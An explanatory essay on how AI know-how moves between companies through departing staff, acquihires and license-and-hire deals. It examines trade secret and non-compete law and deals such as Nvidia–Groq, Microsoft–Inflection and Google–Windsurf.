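# Acquihires, staff moves and trade secret disputes as channels for spreading AI capabilities

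## What AI know-how is and how it can leave a company

Companies that build AI systems learn far more than they publish, and employees take much of that knowledge with them when they leave. Their moves can give other companies the ability to build advanced AI. An engineer may resign and join a rival, or a group of researchers may leave together to start a company. A large firm may buy a startup mainly to employ its team, which the industry has called an acquihire since about 2005. In a newer arrangement, known as a license-and-hire deal or reverse acquihire, the large firm pays to license the startup's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company.

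When workers can change employers freely, pay rises and good methods spread, but a company cannot keep a dangerous or expensive discovery to itself just by securing its servers. How much the law can or should slow this movement depends on what departing workers take with them.

### Files, remembered secrets and skill

Know-how, meaning knowledge of how to build AI systems, takes several forms, and someone's departure affects each very differently. Some is in files, including source code, design documents, experiment logs and, above all, model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some is algorithmic secrets that people carry in memory, which are unpublished methods for training or running models, including knowledge of what failed. Some is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgment that people cannot fully write down. Much of this tacit knowledge belongs to a team that has worked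 together for years rather than to any one member.

For example, a company might spend a year working out a training recipe for a large language model: which text to collect, how to filter and mix it, how large to make the network, how quickly to adjust the weights at each stage, and what further training to add at the end.

An employee who copies the finished weights gives a rival the model itself. With enough computing power, the rival can run it the same day and adapt it with further training, but learns little about how to make the next one. The code and configuration files are more useful in the long run because they contain the exact settings used in training. To use them, the rival still needs the data, the chips, and engineers who can make the software run on its own machines.

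A researcher who takes no files may still remember that one kind of data helped when it was used early in training, that one schedule for adjusting the weights made large runs unstable, and that a promising network design failed after three months of work. A rival that hires this researcher would still have to find the exact settings, mostly through small and fairly inexpensive experiments, but it would avoid the long search among candidate methods. This knowledge loses value as other labs find or publish the same methods.

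Tacit skill is visible when a training run goes wrong. Machines fail, the model's error jumps without warning, and someone has to decide whether to wait, return to a saved copy or change a setting. People who have been through this together know which warnings matter and whom to call. One departing member takes part of that ability, while a rival that hires the whole team gets most of it, along with any methods the team develops later.

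A company can protect some of these forms of know-how better than others. Access controls and download monitoring work on files, and a copied file leaves a trace that a court can examine. No comparable controls or evidence exist for what employees remember or for their skills.

### Four routes

The simplest route is for one person to change employers. The new employer pays a salary, perhaps with a large signing bonus, and gets what that person remembers and can do, while the old employer keeps its files and the rest of its staff. When a team leaves for a rival or to found a startup, its members also take their habit of working together, and the old employer may be unable to continue the project.

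In an acquihire, the buyer takes over a whole company mainly to get its staff. *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?*, an article in the antitrust newsletter Competition on the Merits, describes early acquihires as purchases of small startups, frequently with little or no revenue, whose products the buyer might well shut down. The buyer also comes to own the startup's code, documents and secrets.

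A license-and-hire deal achieves a similar result by contract. The same article divides it into pay for the team, usually structured so that people stay; a non-exclusive license to the startup's intellectual property; and a promise by the startup not to sue over the hiring. Microsoft's deal with the startup Inflection AI is an example. The team needs the license because much of what it knows is bound up with code, tools and algorithms that the startup owns, which it could not safely use without permission. The startup remains a separate company, but often loses the people who made it attractive to the hiring company.

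The owner of the know-how consents to an acquihire or a license-and-hire deal and gets paid for it, but does not consent to the other two routes. Trade secret law mostly deals with transfers made without the owner's consent.

### What a trade secret owner has to prove

Patents are a poor fit for a training recipe because patent applications are normally published. Lawyers told Law360 in *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* that companies are turning to trade secret litigation because other means offer limited protection and competition for engineers is fierce.

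American states have long had their own trade secret laws, and the *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* added a right to sue in federal court. A company suing under the act must show that it owns a trade secret, that the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce (almost any commercial AI system qualifies), and that the defendant misappropriated it.

Information counts as a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A training recipe easily meets the first condition. A careless company may fail the second, which requires it to have restricted access, required confidentiality agreements and generally treated the recipe as secret.

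Misappropriation can happen in two ways. A person may acquire a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means, which include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy. Or a person may disclose or use a secret without consent. The second way covers the ordinary departing employee, who learned the secret lawfully at work but had a duty to keep it confidential. It also covers the new employer if its managers knew, or had reason to know, that the information came from someone who owed such a duty.

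The Act expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation. This is a serious gap for AI companies because several laboratories work on the same problems at once, hire from the same graduate programs and read the same papers. A rival with a similar method may have taken it or developed it independently.

An owner who wins may get an injunction, damages for its loss and for the defendant's unjust gain, or a reasonable royalty in place of damages. For willful and malicious misappropriation, the court may add up to twice the damages. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge may order the seizure of property before the other side is notified. The owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the misappropriation or should have. Owners who sue in bad faith risk paying the defendant's legal fees.

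The law treats a copied configuration file and a remembered training schedule much alike, because both are information and disclosing either breaches the same duty. Disclosure from memory is usually harder to prove. A download log may be enough to show that someone took the file, but the owner of a remembered secret usually has to infer the disclosure from the rival's later work. Misuse of knowledge about failures is even harder to prove. The official commentary to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state statutes, treats proof that a process will not work as potentially valuable information, but it is difficult to show that a rival used a secret by *not* running an experiment.

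### General skill and inevitable disclosure

An employee's general skill and knowledge belong to the employee. Courts have had trouble separating them from the employer's secrets, especially when someone who knows a great deal goes to a direct competitor and has taken nothing. *Locating Inevitable Disclosure's Place in Trade Secret Analysis*, a student note in the Michigan Law Review, places the "inevitable disclosure" theory between protected secrets and unprotected general knowledge. Under this theory, a court may step in because the new job will lead the person to rely on the old employer's secrets, whatever the person intends.

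The leading case comes from the soft drink industry. William Redmond ran PepsiCo's California business, which had revenues above $500 million a year, and in November 1994 he resigned to join Quaker Oats, the maker of Gatorade. He knew PepsiCo's pricing, its marketing plans for 1995 and the markets it planned to target. Although PepsiCo did not allege that he had stolen a formula or a customer list, the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that kept him out of the new job through May 1995 and permanently barred him from disclosing PepsiCo's secrets. The judges likened PepsiCo to a coach whose player had joined the other team with the playbook just before the big game. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, republishes the 1995 opinion.

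The judges distinguished PepsiCo's particular plans from Redmond's "general skills and knowledge", and they relied on a trial judge's finding that Redmond had lied about his plans to leave and could not be trusted. They also approved an earlier ruling about a competitor that had hired Teradyne's staff. Under that ruling, knowing a company's business, leaving it, recruiting former colleagues and entering the same field did not amount to a threat to misuse secrets. On that reasoning, a team of AI researchers who move together to a competitor without taking files or lying would probably be safe, even in a state that accepts inevitable disclosure.

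The case for the theory is older than PepsiCo and is strongest for technical work. Halligan (2026), in *The historical development of the inevitable disclosure doctrine*, traces it through a 1902 decision about glucose manufacture, in which the court thought that a man hired for his knowledge of a rival's process could not serve his new employer in good faith without betraying the old one. In 1963 an Ohio court protected B.F. Goodrich's secrets when the manager of its department making pressure suits for space flight left for a competitor, although nobody had shown that he had disclosed anything. Halligan argues that a secret cannot be recovered once disclosed, so a remedy that waits for proof of disclosure comes too late. He counts at least 17 states that have adopted the doctrine and expects the 2016 Act to increase the number, because it also allows orders against "threatened" misappropriation.

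The Act's wording only partly supports that expectation. Under the Act, a federal court may not prevent a person from entering into an employment relationship. Any conditions it places on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation and "not merely on the information the person knows". The order also may not conflict with a state law against restraints on lawful work. Read literally, these limits would rule out the order that kept Redmond from his job, though a judge could still bar someone in his position from certain decisions if there were evidence of dishonesty. The Act does not override state law, however, so an employer in a state that accepts the doctrine can still try a state claim.

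### California's refusal

Most of the best-known American AI laboratories are in California, whose courts have rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine. FindLaw's *California Court Rejects "Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine"* recounts the decisive case, *Schlage Lock v. Whyte* (2002). Doug Whyte handled a lock maker's sales to the retailer Home Depot, then left for the lock maker's fiercest competitor. Evidence about whether he had taken documents conflicted, and at one point he handed over a garbage bag of shredded papers and a set of destroyed disks. The trial judge resolved the conflict in his favor. The appeals court voiced serious concern about that evidence but refused to apply inevitable disclosure, because the doctrine imposes a non-compete after the fact on a worker who never agreed to one. A non-compete is a contract term that bars a worker from joining a rival for a period after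 leaving.

California employers can still obtain a court order against actual or threatened misappropriation. But they have no case against an honest engineer who takes nothing and conceals nothing, whereas an employer elsewhere may have one. Tyler Paetkau, the employers' lawyer who wrote the FindLaw article, therefore seems to have gone too far when he argued that the two standards might differ only in wording, because similar jobs, close competition and a lack of candor could prove a "threat" much as they had proved "inevitability" elsewhere.

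An actual non-compete would not help the Californian employer either. Section 16600 of the state's business code, as reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), voids every contract that restrains anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5* extends the rule to contracts signed anywhere and at any time, forbids employers to attempt enforcement, and lets workers sue. Courts in other states may not accept that California's law reaches that far, but a researcher who moves to San Francisco from a state that enforces non-competes has a strong position in California.

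One exception covers people who sell their business. A founder who sells a startup in an acquihire may therefore make a binding promise not to compete, which the same person could not do as an ordinary recruit.

### Non-competes elsewhere, and paid waiting

No general federal ban on non-competes is in force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lists its attempt to impose one as finished in its *Regulatory Agenda* of August 2026. The agency proposed the ban in January 2023 and issued a final rule in the spring of 2024, but a federal court in Texas blocked it that August, two weeks before it would have taken effect. In September 2025 the commissioners voted 3–1 to drop their appeals, and in February 2026 they removed the rule from the federal code.

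The FTC now proceeds case by case, asking whether a restriction is greater than the employer's legitimate interests require and weighing those interests against the harm. Its targets so far, reviewed in Morrison Foerster's *FTC Steps Up Targeted Enforcement Against Employee Noncompetes*, have been a pet cremation business, a building services contractor and the pest control company Rollins, which had bound most of its more than 18,000 workers to two-year non-competes. The agency stressed that Rollins's pest control technicians did not need the kind of proprietary information that might justify a non-compete in other circumstances. An AI researcher's access to an unpublished training recipe could well justify one, so this policy offers such people little protection.

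A bill in Congress, announced in Congressman Scott Peters' *Peters, Kean Reintroduce Legislation to Limit Noncompete Agreements, Boost Innovation and Productivity* (2026), would allow non-competes only in certain cases. Another, reported by McGreevy (2026) in *GOP firebrand Luna joins California Democrat Khanna in surprising push*, would ban them for workers earning under $100,000 a year, which would cover hardly anyone who designs frontier models. For now, whether a non-compete is enforceable depends on the state, and many states enforce those that a court finds reasonable.

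Employers in the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, can also use "garden leave", in which an employee who has resigned stays on the payroll through a notice period that may last for months, but does no work and cannot start another job. British courts will also enforce a non-compete after the job ends if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect a legitimate interest such as trade secrets. Garden leave answers part of the Californian objection, since the worker agreed to the wait and is paid for it. The delay helps protect a remembered recipe, which may be out of date by the time the employee starts a new job, but it does much less to protect skill, which lasts.

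### When the owner consents

These restraints do little against an acquihire or a license-and-hire deal. Using a secret with the owner's consent is not misappropriation, and a startup that has promised not to sue over the hiring will not ask a judge to stop its former engineers from working for the new employer. That leaves merger law, beginning with premerger notification.

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act generally requires companies planning an acquisition above a certain size ($133.9 million in 2026) to notify the FTC and the Department of Justice and wait, usually 30 days, before closing. The agencies can investigate and sue over a deal whether or not the companies had to file.

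Buying a startup for more than the threshold generally triggers the duty to notify antitrust authorities before the deal closes, but hiring people, even a whole team, does not. License-and-hire deals have mostly escaped the duty because formally nobody buys the company, and a non-exclusive license, unlike an exclusive one, does not ordinarily count as an acquisition of assets.

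## Deals that license technology and hire the team

In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer pays the shareholders for their shares and gets the whole company. In a license-and-hire deal, the large firm does not buy the company, so the shareholders have to be paid another way. The large firm pays the startup a license fee, and the startup passes most of it on to shareholders through a dividend or stock buyback and keeps the rest.

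The license fee is a poor measure of what the license is worth. It depends heavily on what investors with seats on the startup's board will accept, and they will not let the founders go unless they get their money back, preferably with a profit. When Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff in March 2024, press reports put the payment at about $650 million, of which roughly $620 million was for the license and $30 million for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring. Investors reportedly got back 1.1 to 1.5 times what they had put in. Microsoft could already use OpenAI's models, which were stronger than Inflection's, so it seems unlikely that it paid that much just to use Inflection's software.

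Startup employees usually hold shares or options that vest over about four years, and they lose the unvested part if they leave. The new employer makes up for that loss with restricted stock units, which are promises of its own shares, delivered in stages for as long as the person stays. In California, where non-competes are void, this stock is a company's strongest means of keeping a team it has just paid for. People can still leave, but it may cost them millions of dollars.

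### Nvidia and Groq

Groq, a California startup, designs chips for inference (running trained models). In a March letter to Nvidia, US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) described Groq as an emerging threat to a company with about 90% of the market for high-end data center graphics processors. They cited Groq's claim that its language processing unit (LPU) runs large language models with as little as a tenth of the energy.

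Nvidia and Groq announced their agreement on December 24, 2025. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, had helped start Google's AI chip program, as Mexico Business News' *Nvidia Licenses Groq Chip Tech, Hires CEO in Deal Shift* (2025) noted. He joined Nvidia with Groq's president, Sunny Madra, and "other members of the Groq team", in the words of Paul Hastings (2025), the law firm that advised Groq. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025) reported that Groq would continue independently under a new chief executive. Press reports put the price at $20 billion, nearly three times investors' $6.9 billion valuation of Groq that September.

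Nvidia's accounts confirm most of that figure. According to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), Nvidia paid Groq $13.0 billion at closing and owed another $4 billion within a year. It bought "no customer contracts, existing products, or equity interests". It recorded $2.5 billion of the price as developed technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer cannot tie to identifiable assets. These amounts total $16.9 billion instead of $17 billion because the $4 billion included some interest. Nvidia still owed $3.96 billion in late April 2026 (Nvidia, 2026) and $986 million on July 26, according to its next quarterly report.

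Nvidia attributed the goodwill, which on these figures is 85% of the recorded price, mainly to "the workforce and future development of the licensed technology". This is the clearest statement any buyer has made that it was paying for people and their future work. But the goodwill is only an upper limit on what Nvidia paid for the team. Accounting rules do not let a buyer list a workforce as a separate asset, so its value goes into goodwill with everything else that isn't listed separately, including anything Nvidia paid to remove a competitor. The goodwill could also include some of the technology's value, because Nvidia valued the technology at what it would cost to recreate, which may be far less than it will earn.

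Nvidia's accounts also do not match the deal's legal form. Under American accounting rules, goodwill arises only when a company acquires a business, not when it buys a few assets or a license. Nvidia thus accounted for the deal as the acquisition of a business, although it had bought no part of the company. In its cash flow statement, it put the $13 billion on a line marked "Groq, Inc.", separate from the line for acquisitions. The accounting need not be improper, because accountants and antitrust lawyers define an acquisition differently, but it makes it harder to describe the deal as a license with some hiring attached.

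The remaining $3 billion does not appear in Nvidia's note on Groq. In the shareholder suit, the plaintiffs describe it as restricted Nvidia stock for the employees who moved. Nvidia treats stock that employees earn by staying as pay and expenses it over the years they work, so one would not expect the note to include it in the purchase price. Nvidia granted stock awards worth $9.4 billion to its whole workforce that fiscal year and did not say how much went to people from Groq.

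The number of people who moved is less certain. Nvidia reported only that it had hired "certain Groq employees", and the senators asked it for a percentage. In October 2026, the Korean news report *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전* (권, 2026) put the number at 150 to 200 engineers. *Nvidia Groq Update*, by the technology blogger ossa-ma, had earlier put it at about 550 people, or 90% of the staff. Both could be right if the first counted only engineers and the second counted everyone. Spread evenly, $3 billion of stock would be $15 million each for 200 people or about $5.5 million each for 550.

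ossa-ma also gave the fullest account of how the staff were to be paid. Shares they had already earned brought cash. Unearned shares turned into Nvidia stock on a vesting schedule, at the $20 billion valuation, except for about 50 people who were to get everything in cash at once. If that is right, Nvidia gave up its main means of keeping those 50. The blogger's payout schedule for shareholders was 85% up front, 10% in mid-2026 and 5% at the end of the year. The last installment would be $1 billion, which fits the sum Nvidia still owed in July. The earlier ones fit less well, because $13 billion is only about three-quarters of the license fee.

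### The shareholder suit

Joshua Rubin and Benjamin Serebrin, engineers who had left Groq before the deal, sued over it in Delaware's Court of Chancery in October 2026. According to Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*, they are suing Groq's directors and a former officer, whom they accuse of handing over the technology and the engineers without a stockholder vote or a process aimed at getting the best price. The plaintiffs still hold Groq shares, so they had a claim on the $17 billion that went to all shareholders but none on the $3 billion in Nvidia stock. 金融界's *Groq遭起诉* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on CNBC and the Financial Times, describes their claims that the board had serious conflicts of interest, that managers made large gains, and that the price left out both the future growth of Groq's technology and its extra value inside Nvidia.

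Their most concrete complaint is about tax. Because Nvidia bought no shares, the $17 billion counted as Groq's income. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, the tax could reach about $3.6 billion before any deduction for Groq's past losses. If Nvidia had bought the shares, Groq would have owed nothing on the sale, and only the shareholders would have paid tax on their gains. Nvidia can also deduct the goodwill from its taxable income, which a buyer of shares normally cannot do. At the same rate, that deduction is worth about $3 billion, spread over the 15 years that tax law allows. A board that was bargaining hard could have asked Nvidia to share that benefit through a higher price. A lawsuit could reveal whether Groq's directors tried.

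The $3 billion in staff stock is weaker evidence of a bad bargain. Buyers also pay to retain staff in ordinary acquisitions, because employees who have just become rich need a reason to stay. If Nvidia had put the $3 billion into the license fee, each shareholder would have received nearly 18% more, but Nvidia would then have had to find the retention money elsewhere or lower its offer. On this point, the plaintiffs have a case only if Groq's negotiators accepted a lower price in return for better terms for themselves.

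According to 권, Groq says that the suit has no basis and that the deal brought substantial value to the company, its investors and its employees. The price, nearly three times Groq's valuation a few months earlier, supports the claim about value. The shareholder vote is a harder question for Groq. Delaware law requires shareholders to approve a merger, or a sale of all or substantially all of a company's assets, but a non-exclusive license is ordinarily neither. The plaintiffs will probably have to persuade the judge that the license and the loss of the team together amounted to a sale. They can cite Nvidia's goodwill as evidence, while Groq can point out that it kept its contracts, its products and the right to license its chips to others. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that the department is looking into whether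 the companies chose this form to avoid antitrust review.

### What remained of Groq

Groq kept its cloud service, which outside developers use to run AI models. By ossa-ma's count, the service had 2.5 million developers and Groq had about a tenth of its former staff. Warren and Blumenthal argued that Groq's right to license the chip design to others had lost much of its value, because customers who take a license also want next year's chip, and the people who would design it now work at Nvidia. They also questioned the future of Groq's partnership with the Department of Energy, announced a week before the deal.

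The senators' main example of harm to customers was OpenAI, which had been in talks about using Groq's chips for some of its inference work. The deal "shut down" those talks, according to the Reuters report they cited, and OpenAI later agreed to take three gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia. OpenAI lost one of its few alternatives to Nvidia, but it still had Cerebras, another maker of specialized inference chips, with which it signed a contract worth more than $10 billion in January 2026.

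Groq now plans to deploy Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX racks, which are built on the technology Groq licensed to Nvidia, according to *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* (Downing, 2026). A company that still meant to develop its own chips would be unlikely to do this.

### The other deals

Nvidia had made a similar deal three months earlier with Enfabrica, a startup that makes technology for connecting large numbers of AI chips. Nvidia spent more than $900 million to license the startup's technology and hire its chief executive, according to a CNBC report that Warren and Blumenthal cited. The table compares the Groq deal with the best-known others. Except for Nvidia's license fee and the price of Meta's stake in Scale AI, the prices come from press reports because the buyers published few terms.

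| Deal | Date | Price | People hired | Rights obtained | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection AI | March 2024 | About $650 million | Co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of about 70 staff | Non-exclusive license | A company that turned from its consumer chatbot, Pi, to business customers |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | About $330 million | Chief executive David Luan, other co-founders and much of the team | Non-exclusive license to models and agent technology | A small company under a new chief executive |
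| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and about 30 of 130 staff | Non-exclusive license | The chatbot app and most of the staff |
| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | $14.3 billion | Chief executive Alexandr Wang and a small group | A 49% non-voting stake | The data-labeling business, under a new chief executive |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Chief executive Varun Mohan, co-founder Douglas Chen and about 40 staff | Non-exclusive license | The product, the brand and about 250 staff, which Cognition bought days later |
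| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $17 billion, plus a reported $3 billion in stock | Founder Jonathan Ross, president Sunny Madra and between 150 and 550 others | Non-exclusive license to the LPU | The cloud service, under a new chief executive |
| Google and Mechanize | In talks, August 2026 | About $1.5 billion, proposed | Some specialists in model evaluation and development | Non-exclusive license, proposed | Undecided |

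The Scale AI deal differs from the others because Meta bought shares, though just under half and without votes, so on paper it did not control the company. Scale AI passed the money on to its shareholders, as the startups in the other deals did with their license fees. The Mechanize deal is a proposal. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) relayed a Business Insider story, based on four people familiar with the discussions, that Google and Mechanize were negotiating. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces where AI agents are trained and tested. It had raised only $9.1 million, so repaying investors would explain little of a $1.5 billion price.

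Google paid about $60 million per person hired in the Windsurf deal and $90 million in the Character.AI deal, while Microsoft paid about $9 million in the Inflection deal. These figures are crude because much of the money went to investors. In the Windsurf deal, investors reportedly received about half, and the other half went to pay packages for the 40 or so people Google hired.

### Staff and customers left behind

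Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool, was broken up over a weekend. OpenAI's agreement to buy it for about $3 billion lapsed on a Friday, and Google announced the same day that it was hiring Windsurf's leaders. This left about 250 employees with no chief executive and unsure what their shares were worth. By Monday, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had agreed to buy the rest of the company. Cognition said that every remaining employee would share in the proceeds and that it would waive the waiting periods on their stock. Three weeks later, it laid off about 30 of them and offered the others a buyout.

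*The company is not the capability*, by the lawyers Obhan and Chimni (2026), uses Windsurf as its main example. Google got the research leaders and a license, while Cognition got the intellectual property, the brand, the customers and most of the engineers. The coding tool survived because enough of what it needed had stayed with the company. The paper concludes that a buyer should first list what it needs to keep developing a system, since different people and companies may own each part. An employee or customer of a startup could usefully make the same list.

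Inflection kept its models, but most of the people who had trained them left. It stopped competing with the large laboratories and began selling software to businesses. Character.AI kept most of its staff and its popular app, and increasingly relied on models that other companies had released openly. Adept similarly narrowed its plans. All three stayed in business, but each gave up its founders' original ambition of building the most capable models from scratch. Some might have had to give this up anyway, because training costs were rising fast. Adept had said that continuing on its own path would have taken a great deal of fundraising effort.

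Scale AI's customers were the first to react to Meta's investment. Scale organizes people who write, rank and check training examples for language models, and it had worked for most of the leading laboratories at once. The tasks a laboratory orders show which skills it is trying to improve, and its instructions to workers can reveal parts of its training recipe. Within days of the investment, Google, reportedly Scale's largest customer with about $200 million of planned spending that year, was preparing to take its work elsewhere. OpenAI, which had already been cutting back, also ended its work with Scale. Scale promised that Meta would get no access to other clients' information.

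That promise could cover files, but Wang had run Scale for nine years and took with him whatever he remembered of his clients' plans. He still had a duty to keep their secrets, but a breach involving remembered information would be hard to prove. Clients moved their orders to competitors such as Surge AI and Mercor without waiting for evidence of one. In July 2025 Scale laid off about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff, and ended its work with 500 contractors. Its new chief executive blamed overly fast hiring, which may be partly true, but the lost orders must also have hurt the business.

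### What the hired teams shipped

Nvidia was the quickest to present a product. On March 16, 2026, less than 12 weeks after the announcement, it unveiled an inference processor that used Groq's chip technology, as Warren and Blumenthal noted. The Groq 3 LPX was meant to work alongside Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform, which Nvidia described as being in full production when it reported its results for the quarter to July. A new chip normally takes years to design and manufacture, so most of this one must have existed at Groq before the deal. The speed is good evidence that the licensed design was transferred successfully. Most of the price was for what the engineers will invent at Nvidia, and it is too early to know what that will be.

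In November 2025, four months after hiring the Windsurf team, Google released Antigravity, a programming tool in which the user sets tasks for several AI agents and checks their work. Mohan led the project, which was close to what the team had been building at Windsurf, so again the hires were continuing earlier work. In August 2026 SiliconANGLE still described Google's coding agents as generally considered inferior to Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and gave that as the reason for Google's interest in Mechanize.

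Amazon released Nova Act, its first product from the Adept team, as a research preview in March 2025, nine months after the deal. The model operates a web browser on a user's behalf. Adept had been working since 2022 on software that uses other software. Luan, who led the group, left Amazon in early 2026, less than two years after he arrived.

Microsoft waited the longest for a model from its new team. The former Inflection staff ran its consumer AI products from the start, but the new division did not release a large language model it had trained entirely itself until August 2025, 17 months after the deal. That model, MAI-1-preview, entered a popular public ranking of chatbots in 13th place. Microsoft went on using OpenAI's models for most purposes. In March 2026 it put another executive in charge of its Copilot assistant and left Suleyman to concentrate on building models.

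Character.AI's founders are the best evidence for the view that a few people can matter a great deal. Shazeer had spent two decades at Google and co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He left in 2021 after Google declined to release a chatbot that he and De Freitas had built. Soon after his return he became one of three technical leads of Gemini, Google's main model. In March 2025, seven months after the deal, Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place in the same public ranking by a wide margin. But hundreds of people worked on that model, and Google already had a strong team, its own chips and an earlier Gemini release to build on.

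On this evidence, the time to a release depended heavily on how much was finished when the team moved. Groq's chip and the kind of product Windsurf made were well advanced, while Microsoft asked its new staff to build a division and a training operation. A fast release therefore does not mean that a team was better or that more know-how moved with it.

### Meta's recruiting campaign

Meta's Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers. Meta also had no competitive reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had released such a model in September 2024. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by recruiting people himself. He put Wang in charge of a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and hired about 50 researchers and engineers that summer, many from OpenAI and Google and a few from Anthropic and Apple.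 Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, became chief scientist.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few very senior people had received offers on that scale and that these were not simply signing bonuses. The largest packages reported in the press, more than $200 million for Ruoming Pang of Apple and about $250 million for the young researcher Matt Deitke, were spread over several years and consisted largely of stock. They still raised pay at other companies. In August OpenAI gave about 1,000 employees special bonuses, some worth millions of dollars. People who did not change jobs therefore shared in the benefit, as supporters of free movement would predict.

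The money did not keep everyone at Meta. Two researchers returned to OpenAI within about a month of joining, and one of the managers who had come with Wang from Scale left after about two months. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division but spared the newly hired group. Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's long-standing research laboratory, left soon afterward to start a company. Pang reportedly moved to OpenAI in early 2026, after seven months at Meta. Researchers who leave for a competitor take know-how with them, so a recruiting campaign can also end up giving rivals knowledge of Meta's work.

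The new group's first model, a reasoning model called Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, ten months after the Scale deal. Meta kept its weights private, unlike those of the Llama models. In outside tests it scored well above Llama 4 and a little behind the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta said it could now match Llama 4's ability with less than a tenth of the computing power. That claim bears more directly on know-how than a ranking does, because such a reduction takes better methods, while a company can climb a ranking by buying more chips.

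### Separating the hires from everything else

The best evidence, though not proof, that Meta paid for OpenAI's and Google's methods and received them is the efficiency gain Meta itself reported. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, a laboratory that kept up would need about a third as much computing power after a year. Meta reported a gain more than three times larger.

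The comparison is unreliable for several reasons. First, it starts from Llama 4, which was a poor model for its cost, so a competent team would have beaten the general trend just by correcting that model's mistakes. Companies also tend to make these deals when they have fallen behind, and a laboratory that has just had an unusually bad year will often do better the next, whoever it hires.

Meta's engineers could also learn from newly published research. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a reasoning model, along with the model's weights, and within months many groups had reproduced the main results. A researcher arriving from OpenAI might have saved Meta months by knowing which parts of the method mattered at larger scale and which experiments to skip. But nobody outside Meta can tell how much time it saved through such hires and how much through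 reading published work.

While Meta's staff was changing, its capital spending also rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025, much of it on data centers. More computing power allows more experiments as well as larger models, so it can improve a company's methods without new hires. It also attracts researchers, who want access to chips. Outsiders would therefore struggle to separate the effects of the spending from those of the staff changes.

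Microsoft's slow start is also unclear evidence that these deals fail to transfer capabilities. Under its contract with OpenAI, Microsoft could not pursue artificial general intelligence on its own until the two companies revised their terms in the autumn of 2025. Suleyman has said that the contract also limited the size of the models he could train. Without that limit, his team might have done much better, or it might still have lacked the know-how to build a leading model.

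There is also no record of what would have happened without the deals. If Nvidia had left Groq alone, Ross and his engineers would presumably have finished the same chip and sold it themselves, perhaps to OpenAI, and the technology might have been available just as soon. In that case, Nvidia's contribution to AI capabilities is whatever it added through its larger factory orders and its customers, minus whatever Groq's engineers would have done better as competitors. Neither amount can be worked out from a list of released products.

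## Economic models of why firms buy teams

A large company that wants a startup's engineers could offer them better pay, and in California they could quit and join it the next day. In an acquihire, the company also pays the startup's shareholders, even though they do not own the engineers' future work. The law professors Coyle and Polsky interviewed Silicon Valley founders, investors and lawyers to try to explain this in *Acqui-hiring* (2013).

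A buyer might spend $5 million on a small startup, with $3 million going to pay for the engineers and $2 million to the investors for their shares. *Buying Teams* (Sawicki 2015) points out that such a buyer must think getting the engineers is worth the full $5 million. The engineers could therefore ask for all of it, or split the $2 million with the buyer, and leave their investors with nothing.

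### Why founders share the money

Coyle and Polsky attribute acquihires mostly to founders' concern for their reputation. Founders often want to start another company, and venture capitalists ask one another for references before they invest. Venture capitalists rarely sue a founder who walks out, but "they keep a list", according to an interviewee in Primack's *Attack of the acqui-hires* (2012). Founders may also feel loyal to the people who first backed them. Selling a company also sounds better than quitting one. In Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of "Acqui-hires"* (2012), Coyle imagined a founder telling friends in a bar that he had just sold his company to Google. Most of these startups could not have raised more money, so a sale also spared everyone a public failure.

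Sharing the payment with investors may be less of a sacrifice for founders than it seems. Part of the founders' own payment can count as a capital gain, which is usually taxed less than salary, although Polsky told Primack that the tax authorities would have a strong case against this treatment. Founders also never receive the investors' share themselves, so they tend to see it as a missed gain instead of a loss.

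Buyers go along with this partly to stay on good terms with venture capitalists, who may later have something more valuable to sell. They can also tell existing staff that the newcomers got more because they sold a company. Sawicki doubts this excuse works for long, since colleagues will notice that the buyer threw away most of what it supposedly paid for.

Coyle and Polsky predicted that a norm would develop of giving investors their money back. The Inflection deal fits that prediction, since investors reportedly received slightly more than they had put in. Other parts of the explanation do not apply to license-and-hire deals. A founder who leaves under a license has not sold a company, and so has less to boast about. Taxes may even discourage these deals, given the corporate tax on Groq's license fee. Decency toward investors also would not lead a buyer to pay as much as Nvidia did.

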